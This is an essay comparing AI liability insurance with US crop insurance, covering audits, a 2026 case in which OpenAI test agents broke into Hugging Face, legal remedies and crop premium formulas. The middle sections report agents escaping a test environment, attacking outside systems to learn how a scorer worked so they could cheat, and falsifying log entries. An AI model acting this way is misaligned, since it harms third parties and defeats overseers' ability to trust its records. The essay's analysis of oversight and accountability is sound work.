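The claims about security, testing and incidents are similar to those a crop insurer checks, such as whether a farmer sprayed for weeds. An AI insurer could already make them conditions of cover. If a developer promised to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and then released it without doing so, an auditor could identify the breach without a theory of AI safety.

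Incident logs need extra care because the AI itself may alter them. METR, which also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended protecting the tools that record an AI's actions as critical security infrastructure. An insurer could require the developer to store logs where its AI agents can't change them.

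No audit can yet support the conclusion that a model is safe, and an honest AAL-1 finding would be much narrower. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who spent three weeks testing and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An insurer could treat that finding as evidence that the developer allowed the test and that nothing obvious came up, but not as an estimate of the chance of an insurance claim.

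### Confidentiality, cost and speed

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's November assessment harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could use the missing details to go faster.

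Auditors reply that someone can check the evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then publish a redacted report and give the full one to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An insurer could also require the full report as a condition of cover and refuse to pay a developer that withheld it, as crop insurers do when a farmer withholds records.

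Giving insurers access to developers' confidential information would mean more organisations holding information that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An insurer would need security at least as good as METR's, or would have to rely on an auditor's summary.

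A $1 million audit costs far more than a farm visit. No crop insurer could spend that much on each of three million policies, but an AI insurer would have only a handful of frontier developers to audit. The audit would cost 2% of a $50 million premium, but all of a $1 million one. Brundage and colleagues think that automating audits and spreading the set-up costs over several of them could make each one cheaper. They add that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings.

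Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 × 11) to study one question at one company. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford more of this work. But EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

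Speed is the hardest of these problems, because a company may soon have different models from the ones audited. METR's main benchmark estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. An annual audit would therefore have to cover about as much change as one every two years would have before. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks.

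One recommendation is to match each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically study in depth what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. They would review the company again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for software that changes daily. They would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. AIUC's quarterly tests of AI agents are a modest version of this approach.

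An insurance policy could require the developer to give prompt notice of any major change, as crop insurance requires farmers to do with damage. The deadline should run from the day the developer's own staff start using a new model. Developers use some models internally for months before release and never release others, so an insurer that waited for the public launch could be insuring a model that no auditor had seen.

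## Investigating an AI loss and reducing cover for bad practice

The third premise is that an investigator can tell, after a loss, whether poor practice caused it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this premise because two detailed reports and a lawsuit describe it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

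Suppose OpenAI had held a liability policy that required safe testing, and Hugging Face had made a claim. An adjuster would need to know who lost what, which of OpenAI's practices were at fault, and how much those practices contributed to the losses.

### What was lost and by whom

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked the attack to OpenAI. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its site. It was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. A liability claim would probably start with the cost of this work, but Hugging Face gave no figure for it.

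OpenAI said in its August technical report that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied a private file from a user's account, and used systems belonging to customers of two other companies to store files and relay traffic. OpenAI also had what would be first-party losses, since it had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure and stop work on the model.

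Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences, and to release the agents' records. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). An adjuster could not treat the $100 million as the size of the loss, because Delangue was asking for help with future defence.

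The lawsuits don't establish the amount either. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported in September that the first came from a public interest law group rather than from Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. The state also wants civil penalties. California bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases that the attorney general brings, and this suit is partly such a case. OpenAI would therefore have to pay much of any award itself, whatever the terms of its insurance policy.

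### The practices in question

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

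| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages in a shared software service. Some reach the internet, and an internal team notices both kinds of activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI takes it offline and tightens its controls. |
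| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to link its agents to the attack. It informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluation. |

An adjuster would probably focus on 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI could point out that it repaired the weakness it had found, and that the agents then used another that nobody had known about. But by 7 July it had evidence that these agents would attack the systems around them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

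### What METR's inquiry established

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free model use for their analysis.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat on the evaluation.

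Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

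OpenAI gives a somewhat different motive, saying the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. An adjuster would want to resolve this difference, because better protection of the answers would do little to stop agents that already had them.

The investigators had better records than a crop adjuster usually gets. They received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196 that overlapped with the first. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

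About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators also had so much text to get through that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

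OpenAI also had a lot of control over the inquiry. It set the dates and agreed on a list of seven questions. The questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how far the compromise went or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclosed.

Fortune (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators had little evidence about the decision on 27 June. That decision would matter a great deal to an insurer. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full inquiry, which would include examining whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

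The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They write that they knew a report like theirs could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. An AI insurer could largely avoid this problem by making access a condition of payment, as crop insurers do.

### Good practice, compliance and cause

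METR's inquiry was much more useful on what the agents did than on the three questions that the crop programme keeps separate.

**Was the practice good?** The investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

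That would be a weak defence under the farm rule, since a common practice isn't necessarily a good one. But no agreed standard specified when a developer had to stop an evaluation. The decision to resume on 7 July looks the hardest to defend. An insurer would be in a much stronger position if its contract had required OpenAI to keep such tests stopped until an outsider had reviewed the repairs.

Whether OpenAI complied would depend on what its insurance policy required. If it had promised to keep its test agents isolated from each other, the inquiry shows that it failed to. If it had promised to follow its own incident procedures, the inquiry doesn't settle whether it did. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI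 admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An insurer would want the details of each case, because a repeated failure is harder to excuse than a single unexpected one.

**How much of the loss did it cause?** Nobody has quantified this. The best evidence concerns the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This helps explain why the agents started looking for ways to cheat, but it doesn't show how much of Hugging Face's loss OpenAI would have prevented by removing those tasks.

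Unlike a crop adjuster, an AI investigator can rerun the event with a precaution in place. OpenAI tried this after the attack and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company whose conduct is in question. The outside investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. An insurance policy could require the developer to preserve the model and let the insurer's experts test it, much as crop insurers require farmers to leave sample strips.

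An adjuster can often divide a farm loss between causes, but even a good rerun might not make that possible for an AI loss. In the OpenAI case, the attack might not have happened if staff had stopped the evaluations in June, if the test environment had held, or if the hacking filters had been on. If preventing any one of these failures would have prevented the whole loss, each is responsible for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 300%. To reduce a payment by part of the loss, an insurer would need to agree in advance how to divide it, for example by setting a fixed percentage for each broken condition.

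### The insurer's legal tools

An insurer that finds poor practice after a loss has several options, and they differ in how much it has to prove.

An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, such as damage from any test the developer runs with internet access. The insurer usually has to show that the exclusion applies. If the exclusion is worded to apply to losses caused by poor practice, the insurer also has to prove that poor practice caused the loss.

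A warranty is a promise by the policyholder that something is true or will remain true. Traditionally, breaking one released the insurer from liability even if the breach had nothing to do with the loss. Many places have softened that rule. Under the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't use a broken safety term to deny or reduce a claim if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the way it occurred.

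The insurer can also pay part of the claim, as crop insurers do through assigned production. The UK act lets insurers reduce a claim in another way if the policyholder carelessly misdescribed the risk when buying the policy. If the insurer charged $5 million but would have charged $8 million had it known the truth, it can pay five-eighths of the claim. The insurer needs a credible price for the true risk, but it doesn't need to know what caused the loss.

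The harshest option is rescission, in which the insurer treats the policy as if it had never existed because the customer made an important misstatement to get it. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims.

*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows how this can work in cyber insurance. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, not the server the attackers compromised. Travelers asked a federal court to void the policy. Within about two months, the two sides agreed to rescind it, so the court never ruled on the dispute.

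Travelers relied on one specific statement that an investigator could compare with the facts, so it didn't need to show that its customer's security was bad overall. An AI insurer could similarly ask a developer to state in writing that every test of hacking ability runs without internet access. But Travelers found the problem only after the attack. A check before it sold the policy might have led the customer to fix it.

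### When the victim is someone else

A ransomware attack mainly harms the company that bought the insurance, and a failed crop harms the farmer, so in both cases the insurer can withhold money from the party that was careless. If an insurer withholds money under an AI developer's liability policy, the developer still owes the damages but may be unable to pay them, leaving the victims to bear the loss.

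Suppose a developer's agents cause $200 million of harm to other companies. The developer is legally liable for all of it and has an insurance policy with a limit of at least $200 million. An investigator finds that half the harm happened because the developer broke a safety condition. The table compares a developer that can pay whatever it owes with one that has only $20 million left, ignoring legal costs and any returned premium.

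| Insurer's response | Victims receive if the developer can pay | Victims receive if it has $20 million | Insurer's final cost in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay half the claim | $200 million | $120 million | $100 million; $100 million |
| Rescind the policy | $200 million | $20 million | $0; $0 |
| Pay the victims in full, then recover half from the developer | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million; $180 million |

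For the solvent developer, reducing the payment works much as it does on a farm. The victims are paid in full, and the developer pays $100 million for its own poor practice. The other developer has only $20 million, so the same reduction leaves its victims $80 million short, although they had no say in how it tested its models. Rescission leaves them $180 million short. The developer loses its $20 million under all three arrangements, so the harsher ones don't punish it any further.

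The largest developers could pay $100 million. The problem is more likely to arise with a smaller developer, or with a disaster so large that even a rich developer couldn't cover its share.

The third arrangement has a precedent in trucking. US federal rules require many interstate trucking companies to have an insurance endorsement called MCS-90 or another form of financial security. Under the endorsement, the insurer must pay members of the public who win a judgment against the company, up to a set amount, even if the policy would not otherwise have covered the accident. The insurer can then demand the money back from the company. An AI policy would need an equally explicit right of repayment, because courts generally don't let an insurer sue its own customer over a loss the policy covers.

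This protects victims, but if the developer has only $20 million, the insurer can recover only that much of the $100 million it is owed. The insurer in the example therefore ends up $80 million worse off than if it had halved the payment. It would probably charge more for such a policy, or refuse to offer one unless the law made this cover compulsory. The extra exposure does give it a stronger reason to insist on audits before a loss.

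The insurer could ask for security in advance, such as a bank guarantee. Some American employers insure against workplace injuries this way. The insurer pays the injured worker in full, bills the employer for an agreed share and holds security in case the employer can't pay. For an AI developer, a $100 million guarantee would cover the whole repayment in the example, but only a tenth of a $1 billion repayment. It would also tie up money or credit, and a smaller developer might not have enough of either.

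The penalty could instead apply only to the developer's first-party cover. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the insurer would pay the victims' valid claims in full but refuse to pay for rebuilding the developer's own systems. This is closer to what happens to a farmer, since the party that broke the condition loses its own payment. But the penalty would be small if most of the damage was to others, and a developer with only liability cover would face no penalty.

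## How crop insurance prices farming practice

The fourth premise of the comparison with AI is that an insurer can set premiums according to how practices affect losses. The crop programme does this mostly indirectly, through a farm's past yields and separate rates for a few broad practices such as irrigation. It also tried a direct discount from 2008 to 2011, when corn farmers in some states paid lower premiums if they planted seed that the Risk Management Agency (RMA) accepted as less risky.

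### From past yields to a premium

The premium rate is the premium as a share of the insured value, so a farmer with $100,000 of cover and a 5% rate has a premium of $5,000 before the subsidy. USDA Risk Management Agency's *Premium Calculation* (2026), a draft specification for the 2027 reinsurance year, gives the formula for the main yield and revenue policies. Without its later adjustments, the formula is:

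premium rate = reference rate × (rate yield ÷ reference yield)^exponent + fixed load

The reference yield is a typical yield for the crop and practice in the county. A farm with that yield pays the reference rate plus the fixed load. The fixed load is the same for every farm and helps pay for rare, widespread disasters. The exponent is negative, so the rate falls as the farm's yield rises.

The rate yield is the average of the farm's own yield history. It equals the approved yield unless the farmer chooses an option that raises the approved yield, such as leaving out a disastrous year. Leaving out that year gives the farmer a higher guarantee, but RMA still counts it when setting the rate.

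Suppose, for illustration, that the reference rate is 0.05, the reference yield is 160 bushels an acre, the exponent is −1.5 and the fixed load is 0.01. A farm that averages 180 bushels has a rate of 0.05 × (180/160)^−1.5 + 0.01, or about 5.2%. A farm that averages 150 bushels has a rate of about 6.5%. RMA treats any yield ratio below 0.5 as 0.5 and any above 1.5 as 1.5, so rates in this county would range from 3.7% to 15.1%.

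| Farm's average yield (bushels an acre) | Premium rate | Insured value per acre | Premium per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.1% | $270 | $41 |
| 150 | 6.5% | $506 | $33 |
| 160 | 6.0% | $540 | $32 |
| 180 | 5.2% | $608 | $32 |
| 240 | 3.7% | $810 | $30 |

The table assumes 75% coverage and a price of $4.50 a bushel. At a yield of 180 bushels an acre, the guarantee is 135 bushels an acre, the insured value is $607.50 and the premium is $31.59. The actual insurance price for corn in 2026 was $4.62, according to KJO 105.5's *Crop insurance prices set for 2026 planting season*.

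Under the subsidy rates in the USDA Risk Management Agency's *One Big Beautiful Amendment*, the government covers 60% of this farmer's premium at 75% coverage, and the farmer pays the remaining $12.64 an acre, or $6,318 on 500 acres. A farmer who insures all their corn in a county as a single unit gets an 80% subsidy and would pay $6.32 an acre, before counting the lower premium rate that such units usually get.

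The real premium at 75% coverage would be somewhat higher, because RMA sets the county rate for 65% coverage and multiplies it by a further factor for other levels. *A Comprehensive Review of the RMA APH and COMBO Rating Methodology* (Coble, Knight and colleagues, 2010) explains that this factor includes an allowance for farmers' weaker incentive to produce when they have more coverage. RMA therefore charges for moral hazard, but without distinguishing between careful and careless farmers at the same coverage level.

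### How much better practice saves

If better practice raises a farm's average yield from 150 to 180 bushels an acre, the farmer's share of the premium for the same $607.50 of cover falls from $15.80 to $12.64, a saving of $3.16 an acre. Without the subsidy, the saving would be $7.90.

The extra 30 bushels are worth $135 an acre at $4.50 a bushel, which gives the farmer a much stronger reason to farm well than the lower premium does. The indemnity the farmer could lose is also larger than the premium savings, at $90 an acre in the earlier example of poor weed control.

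The saving also arrives slowly. Suppose the farm has ten years of records averaging 150 bushels, and the new practice produces 180 bushels every year. Each new harvest replaces an old one and adds three bushels to the average. The rate falls from 6.5% to 6.3% after one year and 5.8% after five, and reaches 5.2% only after ten. The rate would fall faster for a farm with four years of records, because its fifth harvest would count for a fifth of the average.

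Bad weather can hide the gain from better practice. One drought harvest of 90 bushels instead of 180 lowers a ten-year average by nine bushels, which cancels three years of that gain.

RMA limits how much a farmer's rate can rise when it revises its reference values. It normally calculates the rate with this year's values and again with last year's, and charges no more than 1.2 times the rate based on last year's values. Both calculations use the farm's current yield record, so the limit doesn't protect farmers from increases caused by falling yields.

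The formula replaced a cruder system of fixed rates. Before 2001, the USDA Risk Management Agency (RMA) published one rate for each span of yields, typically nine spans per crop, according to its *Crop Revenue Coverage Continuous Rating Premium Rate Calculation Guide*. A farmer whose yield rose by several bushels without reaching the next span got no rate reduction.

### What an average yield leaves out

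RMA justifies the formula by arguing that farms with higher yields than their neighbours are less likely, on average, to fall below their own guarantees, because their yields tend to vary less in proportion to their average. But Coble and colleagues point out that Barry Goodwin, a contributor to their review, found in 1994 that this relationship was "tenuous" and differed considerably from farm to farm.

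Two farms can have the same average yield and very different risks. One might harvest 160 bushels an acre every year, while another alternates between 100 and 220. Both would have a 6% rate and a 120-bushel guarantee in the example. The steady farm would never make a yield claim, while the other would claim for 20 bushels an acre every second year. A practice that prevents bad harvests without raising the average therefore does not lower a farm's rate through the formula. Goodwin recommended accounting for how much each farm's yield varies.

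The average also reflects both the farmer's skill and the quality of the soil, so a careless farmer on deep, fertile land can pay a lower rate than a careful one on thin soil. That may be fair as insurance, since the fertile farm may be the safer one, but it makes the premium a poor measure of how well someone farms. Coble and colleagues recommended studying whether RMA could use soil and other site information to set individual rates.

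Four to ten harvests are also a small sample, so some farms have high averages because they were lucky with the weather. That makes it hard to estimate how steeply rates should fall as yields rise. An internal memo from 2008 recommended a new statistical method, which produced exponents much closer to zero than those RMA was using. With an exponent of −1 in the example, the rates would be 5.4% at 180 bushels and 6.3% at 150, and the gap between the two farms would shrink from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9.

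RMA also has to choose the right reference yield. In 2010 it based the reference yield on estimates for all farms in the county, insured or not, but based the reference rate on insured farms' losses. If all farms averaged 150 bushels and insured farms averaged 160, a typical insured farm would look better than average and pay too little. Coble and colleagues recommended using insured farms for both.

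### Separate rates for irrigated and organic crops

RMA can also charge a different rate for a whole category of practice, which changes the premium that same year, before new yields are recorded.

For irrigation, RMA compares indemnities as a share of insured value for irrigated and unirrigated crops across a group of counties, then adjusts the result for how common each practice is in a particular county. Suppose that over many years insurers in a region paid 2 cents for every dollar of irrigated corn they insured, 6 cents for unirrigated corn and 5 cents overall. Dividing each practice's figure by the overall figure gives regional factors of 0.4 for irrigated corn and 1.2 for unirrigated corn.

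In a county where half the insured value is irrigated, factors of 0.4 for irrigated land and 1.2 for unirrigated land average 0.8. RMA divides each factor by 0.8, which gives 0.5 and 1.5. If the county's losses average 4% of insured value, the irrigated rate is 2% and the unirrigated rate is 6%. Insurers still collect 4% overall, but farmers with the riskier practice pay more of it.

In 2010 RMA applied these factors to only part of the rate. If every farmer in the example also paid an unadjusted 1%, the rates would be 3% and 7%, so unirrigated corn would cost about 2.3 times as much to insure although its losses were three times as high. Coble and colleagues recommended applying the factors more widely to correct this.

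Even with millions of policies, RMA has to compromise on which farms to compare. A small group of counties has similar weather but may have too few claims, and adding counties brings in more claims from farms that are less alike. In the western states, where rainfall changes over short distances, RMA has tended to use smaller groups. The choice has depended largely on the judgement of its regional offices. RMA also leaves out insured units that mix practices, because nobody can tell which practice the losses belong to. The rate for a rare practice may be the same as the usual one.

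An insurance program can also charge one category of farmers a different price before it has measured how much their risk differs. In the late 2000s organic farmers paid a 5% surcharge, according to the Organic Seed Alliance, an advocacy group. When the group asked for research to support the surcharge, an official of the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC) said that organic farming was riskier but that the FCIC was still collecting data on how much riskier.

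These categories are broad. A farmer who irrigates at the right time pays the same category rate as one who irrigates too late, until the difference appears in their yields.

### A discount for genetically modified seed

The Biotech Yield Endorsement gave farmers a lower insurance rate for a specific precaution, planting corn hybrids with three traits developed by the seed company Monsanto. Two traits protected the plant against insects, one above ground and one at the roots, and the third let farmers spray the weedkiller glyphosate without harming the corn. In 2008, the endorsement applied to unirrigated corn grown for grain in Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Minnesota.

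Monsanto and Western Agricultural Insurance Company proposed the discount. The FCIC's board approved it in September 2007 under section 523(d) of the Federal Crop Insurance Act, which lets approved insurance providers (AIPs), alone or with a private partner, propose premium reductions for lower risk. Five expert reviewers examined the proposal before the board approved it, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Biotech Yield Endorsement*.

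The board considered whether the reduction was large enough to matter, whether existing rates already reflected it, and whether someone independent could efficiently confirm that a farmer qualified. It also wanted credible data and a way to adjust the discount each year. Another criterion was that neither the farmer nor an outsider could control the basis for the reduction. Since farmers choose their seed, this probably means that nobody should be able to change the protection after planting, which would rule out a discount for something like careful weeding.

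Monsanto supplied three years of field trials, which indicated that its hybrids lost less yield than conventional ones under drought and other stress, according to University of Illinois Extension's *The Biotech Yield Endorsement (BYE)* (2008). Its estimates for a farm in Sangamon County, Illinois, with an approved yield of 170 bushels show how the discount varied:

| Coverage level | Yield policy, premium per acre | Reduction | Revenue policy, premium per acre | Reduction |
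|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $4.33 to $2.71 | 37% | $7.84 to $5.77 | 26% |
| 75% | $8.57 to $6.21 | 28% | $15.70 to $12.58 | 20% |
| 85% | $19.59 to $15.69 | 20% | $37.45 to $32.12 | 14% |

The reduction was smaller on revenue policies, where RMA discounted only the part of the premium that covered yield because the seed did not protect against falling prices. It was also smaller in southern Illinois than farther north. Across all policies in the four states, RMA expected an average cut of about 13%. CropLife's *Monsanto Offers Low-Risk Premiums* put it at about 14% and reported that farmers would save more than $2 an acre on their share of the premium.

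### The objection to Monsanto's evidence

Monsanto, which sold the seed, had also produced the evidence for the discount. In a post it labeled sarcastic and not objective, the Organic Seed Alliance reported that an FCIC official said the trials didn't need outside verification because Monsanto had data from thousands of acres. The Alliance also complained that one FCIC board member was a dealer for a Monsanto seed brand.

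The objection stands however many acres the trials covered, because a seed company can choose where to run its trials, which hybrids to compare and which results to emphasise, and adding acres doesn't correct a biased design. The five reviewers could look for such problems in what Monsanto submitted, but that isn't the same as running a separate trial.

Trials of some kind still made sense, because if RMA had simply compared the claims of farmers who bought the seed with the claims of those who didn't, it might have been measuring better land or more careful management. In a well-run trial, both kinds of seed grow in the same conditions.

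RMA also planned to review the discount every year using new trial results and its own loss data. Its first handbook for the scheme told AIPs to identify yields from the discounted land separately in the farm's records, which would have helped with such a review, but RMA withdrew that procedure in September 2008. AIPs still marked the discounted units on acreage reports, so RMA could at least compare claims on those units with claims on others.

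### Proving what was in the field

To get the discount, a farmer had to plant at least 75% of a unit's insured corn acres with a qualifying hybrid, grown for grain without irrigation. The threshold left room for the refuge of other corn that the Environmental Protection Agency required. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pilot Biotech Yield Endorsement Insurance Standards Handbook* (2008) gives the example of a farmer who plants all 640 acres of a unit with qualifying seed but irrigates 165 of them. Only the other 475 acres, or 74%, count, so the farmer gets no discount.

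The farmer had to submit a signed statement, another from each seed dealer, and invoices for seed bought and returned. The AIP then checked that the farmer had enough seed, normally counting 2.7 acres per unit. In the handbook's example, 265 units would plant about 715 acres. This check could show that a farmer had bought enough seed, but not that the farmer had planted it on the insured land.

Approved insurance providers checked the farms covered by a random 3% of discounted policies with less than $500,000 of insured value and 5% of larger ones. They also had to check every discounted policy with claims above $100,000. They drew the random samples on four dates between 15 July and 5 September, partly so that they could collect leaves while the plants were still green.

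On a farm in the random sample, the AIP took leaves from ten plants in each discounted unit. The plants had to be at least 100 feet apart and 100 feet from the edge of the field. An independent laboratory picked three of the leaves, and the unit passed if at least two had the right traits. A farmer whose unit failed could ask for a second set of ten leaves, but the AIP didn't have to agree.

The leaf test could miss much of the cheating. If a farmer planted ordinary seed on half the land declared as qualifying, three random leaves would pass about half the time. With a 3% chance of selection each year, the test would catch that farmer in about 1.5% of years. But the farmer would also need invoices for seed they never planted, or a dealer willing to sign a false statement, and a large claim would trigger another check of those papers.

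Under the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Pilot Biotech Yield Endorsement*, breaking the terms on any discounted unit voided the whole policy, and the farmer might still owe 20% of the premium. A farmer who cheated to save $2 an acre could therefore lose hundreds of dollars an acre in cover. The scheme rewarded good practice with a discount, but it still relied on the threat of not paying claims.

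### Why the seed discount ended

In August 2008 the FCIC's board approved more seed technologies and states on the condition that RMA combine them in a single scheme. The resulting Biotechnology Endorsement ran from 2009 to 2011 and eventually covered twelve states. It kept the 75% rule but left high-risk land out of the calculation (USDA Risk Management Agency, *Pilot Biotechnology Endorsement (BE) Insurance Standards Handbook*, 2008). In the final year, RMA added another product, Optimum AcreMax 1, to the list of qualifying seed (USDA Risk Management Agency, *Pilot Biotechnology Endorsement (BE) and Insurance Standards Handbook*, 2011).

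The FCIC's board then ended the discount, starting with crop year 2012, to simplify the programme (Bruynis, 2011, *RMA Makes Changes in Biotech Endorsement Program and Streamlines Crop Reporting Dates*). RMA said it would consider lowering the base rates for corn in the same area.

Lowering everyone's rate makes sense once most farmers have adopted a precaution, such as planting a lower-risk seed. If 90% of farmers earn a 14% discount on a $100 premium, insurers collect an average of $87.40. Charging everybody $87.40 brings in the same money without having to check certificates, invoices or leaf tests. Farmers who still plant other seed then pay too little for their risk, but there aren't many of them.

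Corn premium rates fell by an average of 7% for 2012, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA plans to lower many crop insurance premium rates*, but this may not have replaced the discount. RMA's administrator, William Murphy, attributed the change to better methods for setting rates, and soybean rates fell by 9% although the discount scheme had never covered soybeans.

### Five dollars an acre for cover crops

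Iowa pays farmers $5 an acre towards their crop insurance premiums for growing cover crops, and states including Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin have offered similar schemes. Iowa's payment reduces the farmer's bill, as the seed discount did, but it uses public money to cover part of an unchanged premium. RMA lowered the premium itself for the seed discount because it expected smaller claims.

For the farm with the $31.59 premium, the $5 discount is about 16% of the total and 40% of the farmer's share. An insurer could justify a discount that large only if cover crops reduced expected claims by $5 an acre. Iowa can pay it on any eligible field because it wants cleaner water and healthier soil, even if the cover crop has no effect on the risk of a claim.

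### Discounts for a good record

The Federal Crop Insurance Act generally bans discounts and rebates not specified in the policy, but it makes an exception for a "performance-based discount", as OpenJurist's *7 USC 1508* shows. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation may give this discount to farmers whose insurance or production record is good compared with that of others growing the same crop in the same area. The exception was still in the United States Code in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

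The FCIC came close to using this power. In July 2010, USDA Risk Management Agency (2010) told Congress that it planned a discount or refund funded from savings. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *General Administrative Regulations; Good-Performance Refunds* (2011), a proposed rule, set out the details and would have returned up to $75 million a year.

A farmer insured for seven to ten of the previous ten years would have qualified for a refund only if they had losses in no more than one year. A farmer insured for four to six years would have qualified only if they had no losses. The FCIC would have subtracted the farmer's indemnities over the period from the premiums they had paid and refunded a percentage of the difference. At a refund rate of 8%, a farmer who had paid $20,000 and collected $5,000 would have received $1,200. Beginning farmers would have had easier requirements but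 received half the percentage. The FCIC expected the average refund in 2011 to be slightly over $1,000.

The FCIC argued that refunds would encourage sound management and discourage small claims. But a farmer can also avoid claims by being lucky, farming in a safe location or not reporting losses. The proposed test also didn't compare farmers with their neighbours, although the Act describes a good record in those terms. A skilled farmer with two losses in ten years would have received nothing, even if every other farmer in the county had suffered five.

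In February 2011 Murphy expected to send the rule for final approval within weeks but wasn't sure how long the refunds would last with Congress looking for savings, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Subsidy cuts could mean coverage cutbacks, crop insurers told*. The FCIC does not appear to have issued a final rule or adopted any other discount under this power.

### Why direct discounts are rare

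A direct discount can reward the same improvement twice. If a better seed raises a farm's yields, the formula already lowers the farm's rate as those yields enter its average. To avoid double-counting, RMA would have to estimate how much of the benefit the average does not yet reflect, and that amount shrinks each year as new yields are added.

The evidence is also expensive. Monsanto had reason to pay for three years of trials because a discount would help it sell seed. Nobody earns much from proving that farmers who walk their fields every week make smaller claims. RMA can't easily learn this from its own records, because farmers don't report how often they walk their fields, and those who walk them often may also be better at other parts of farming.

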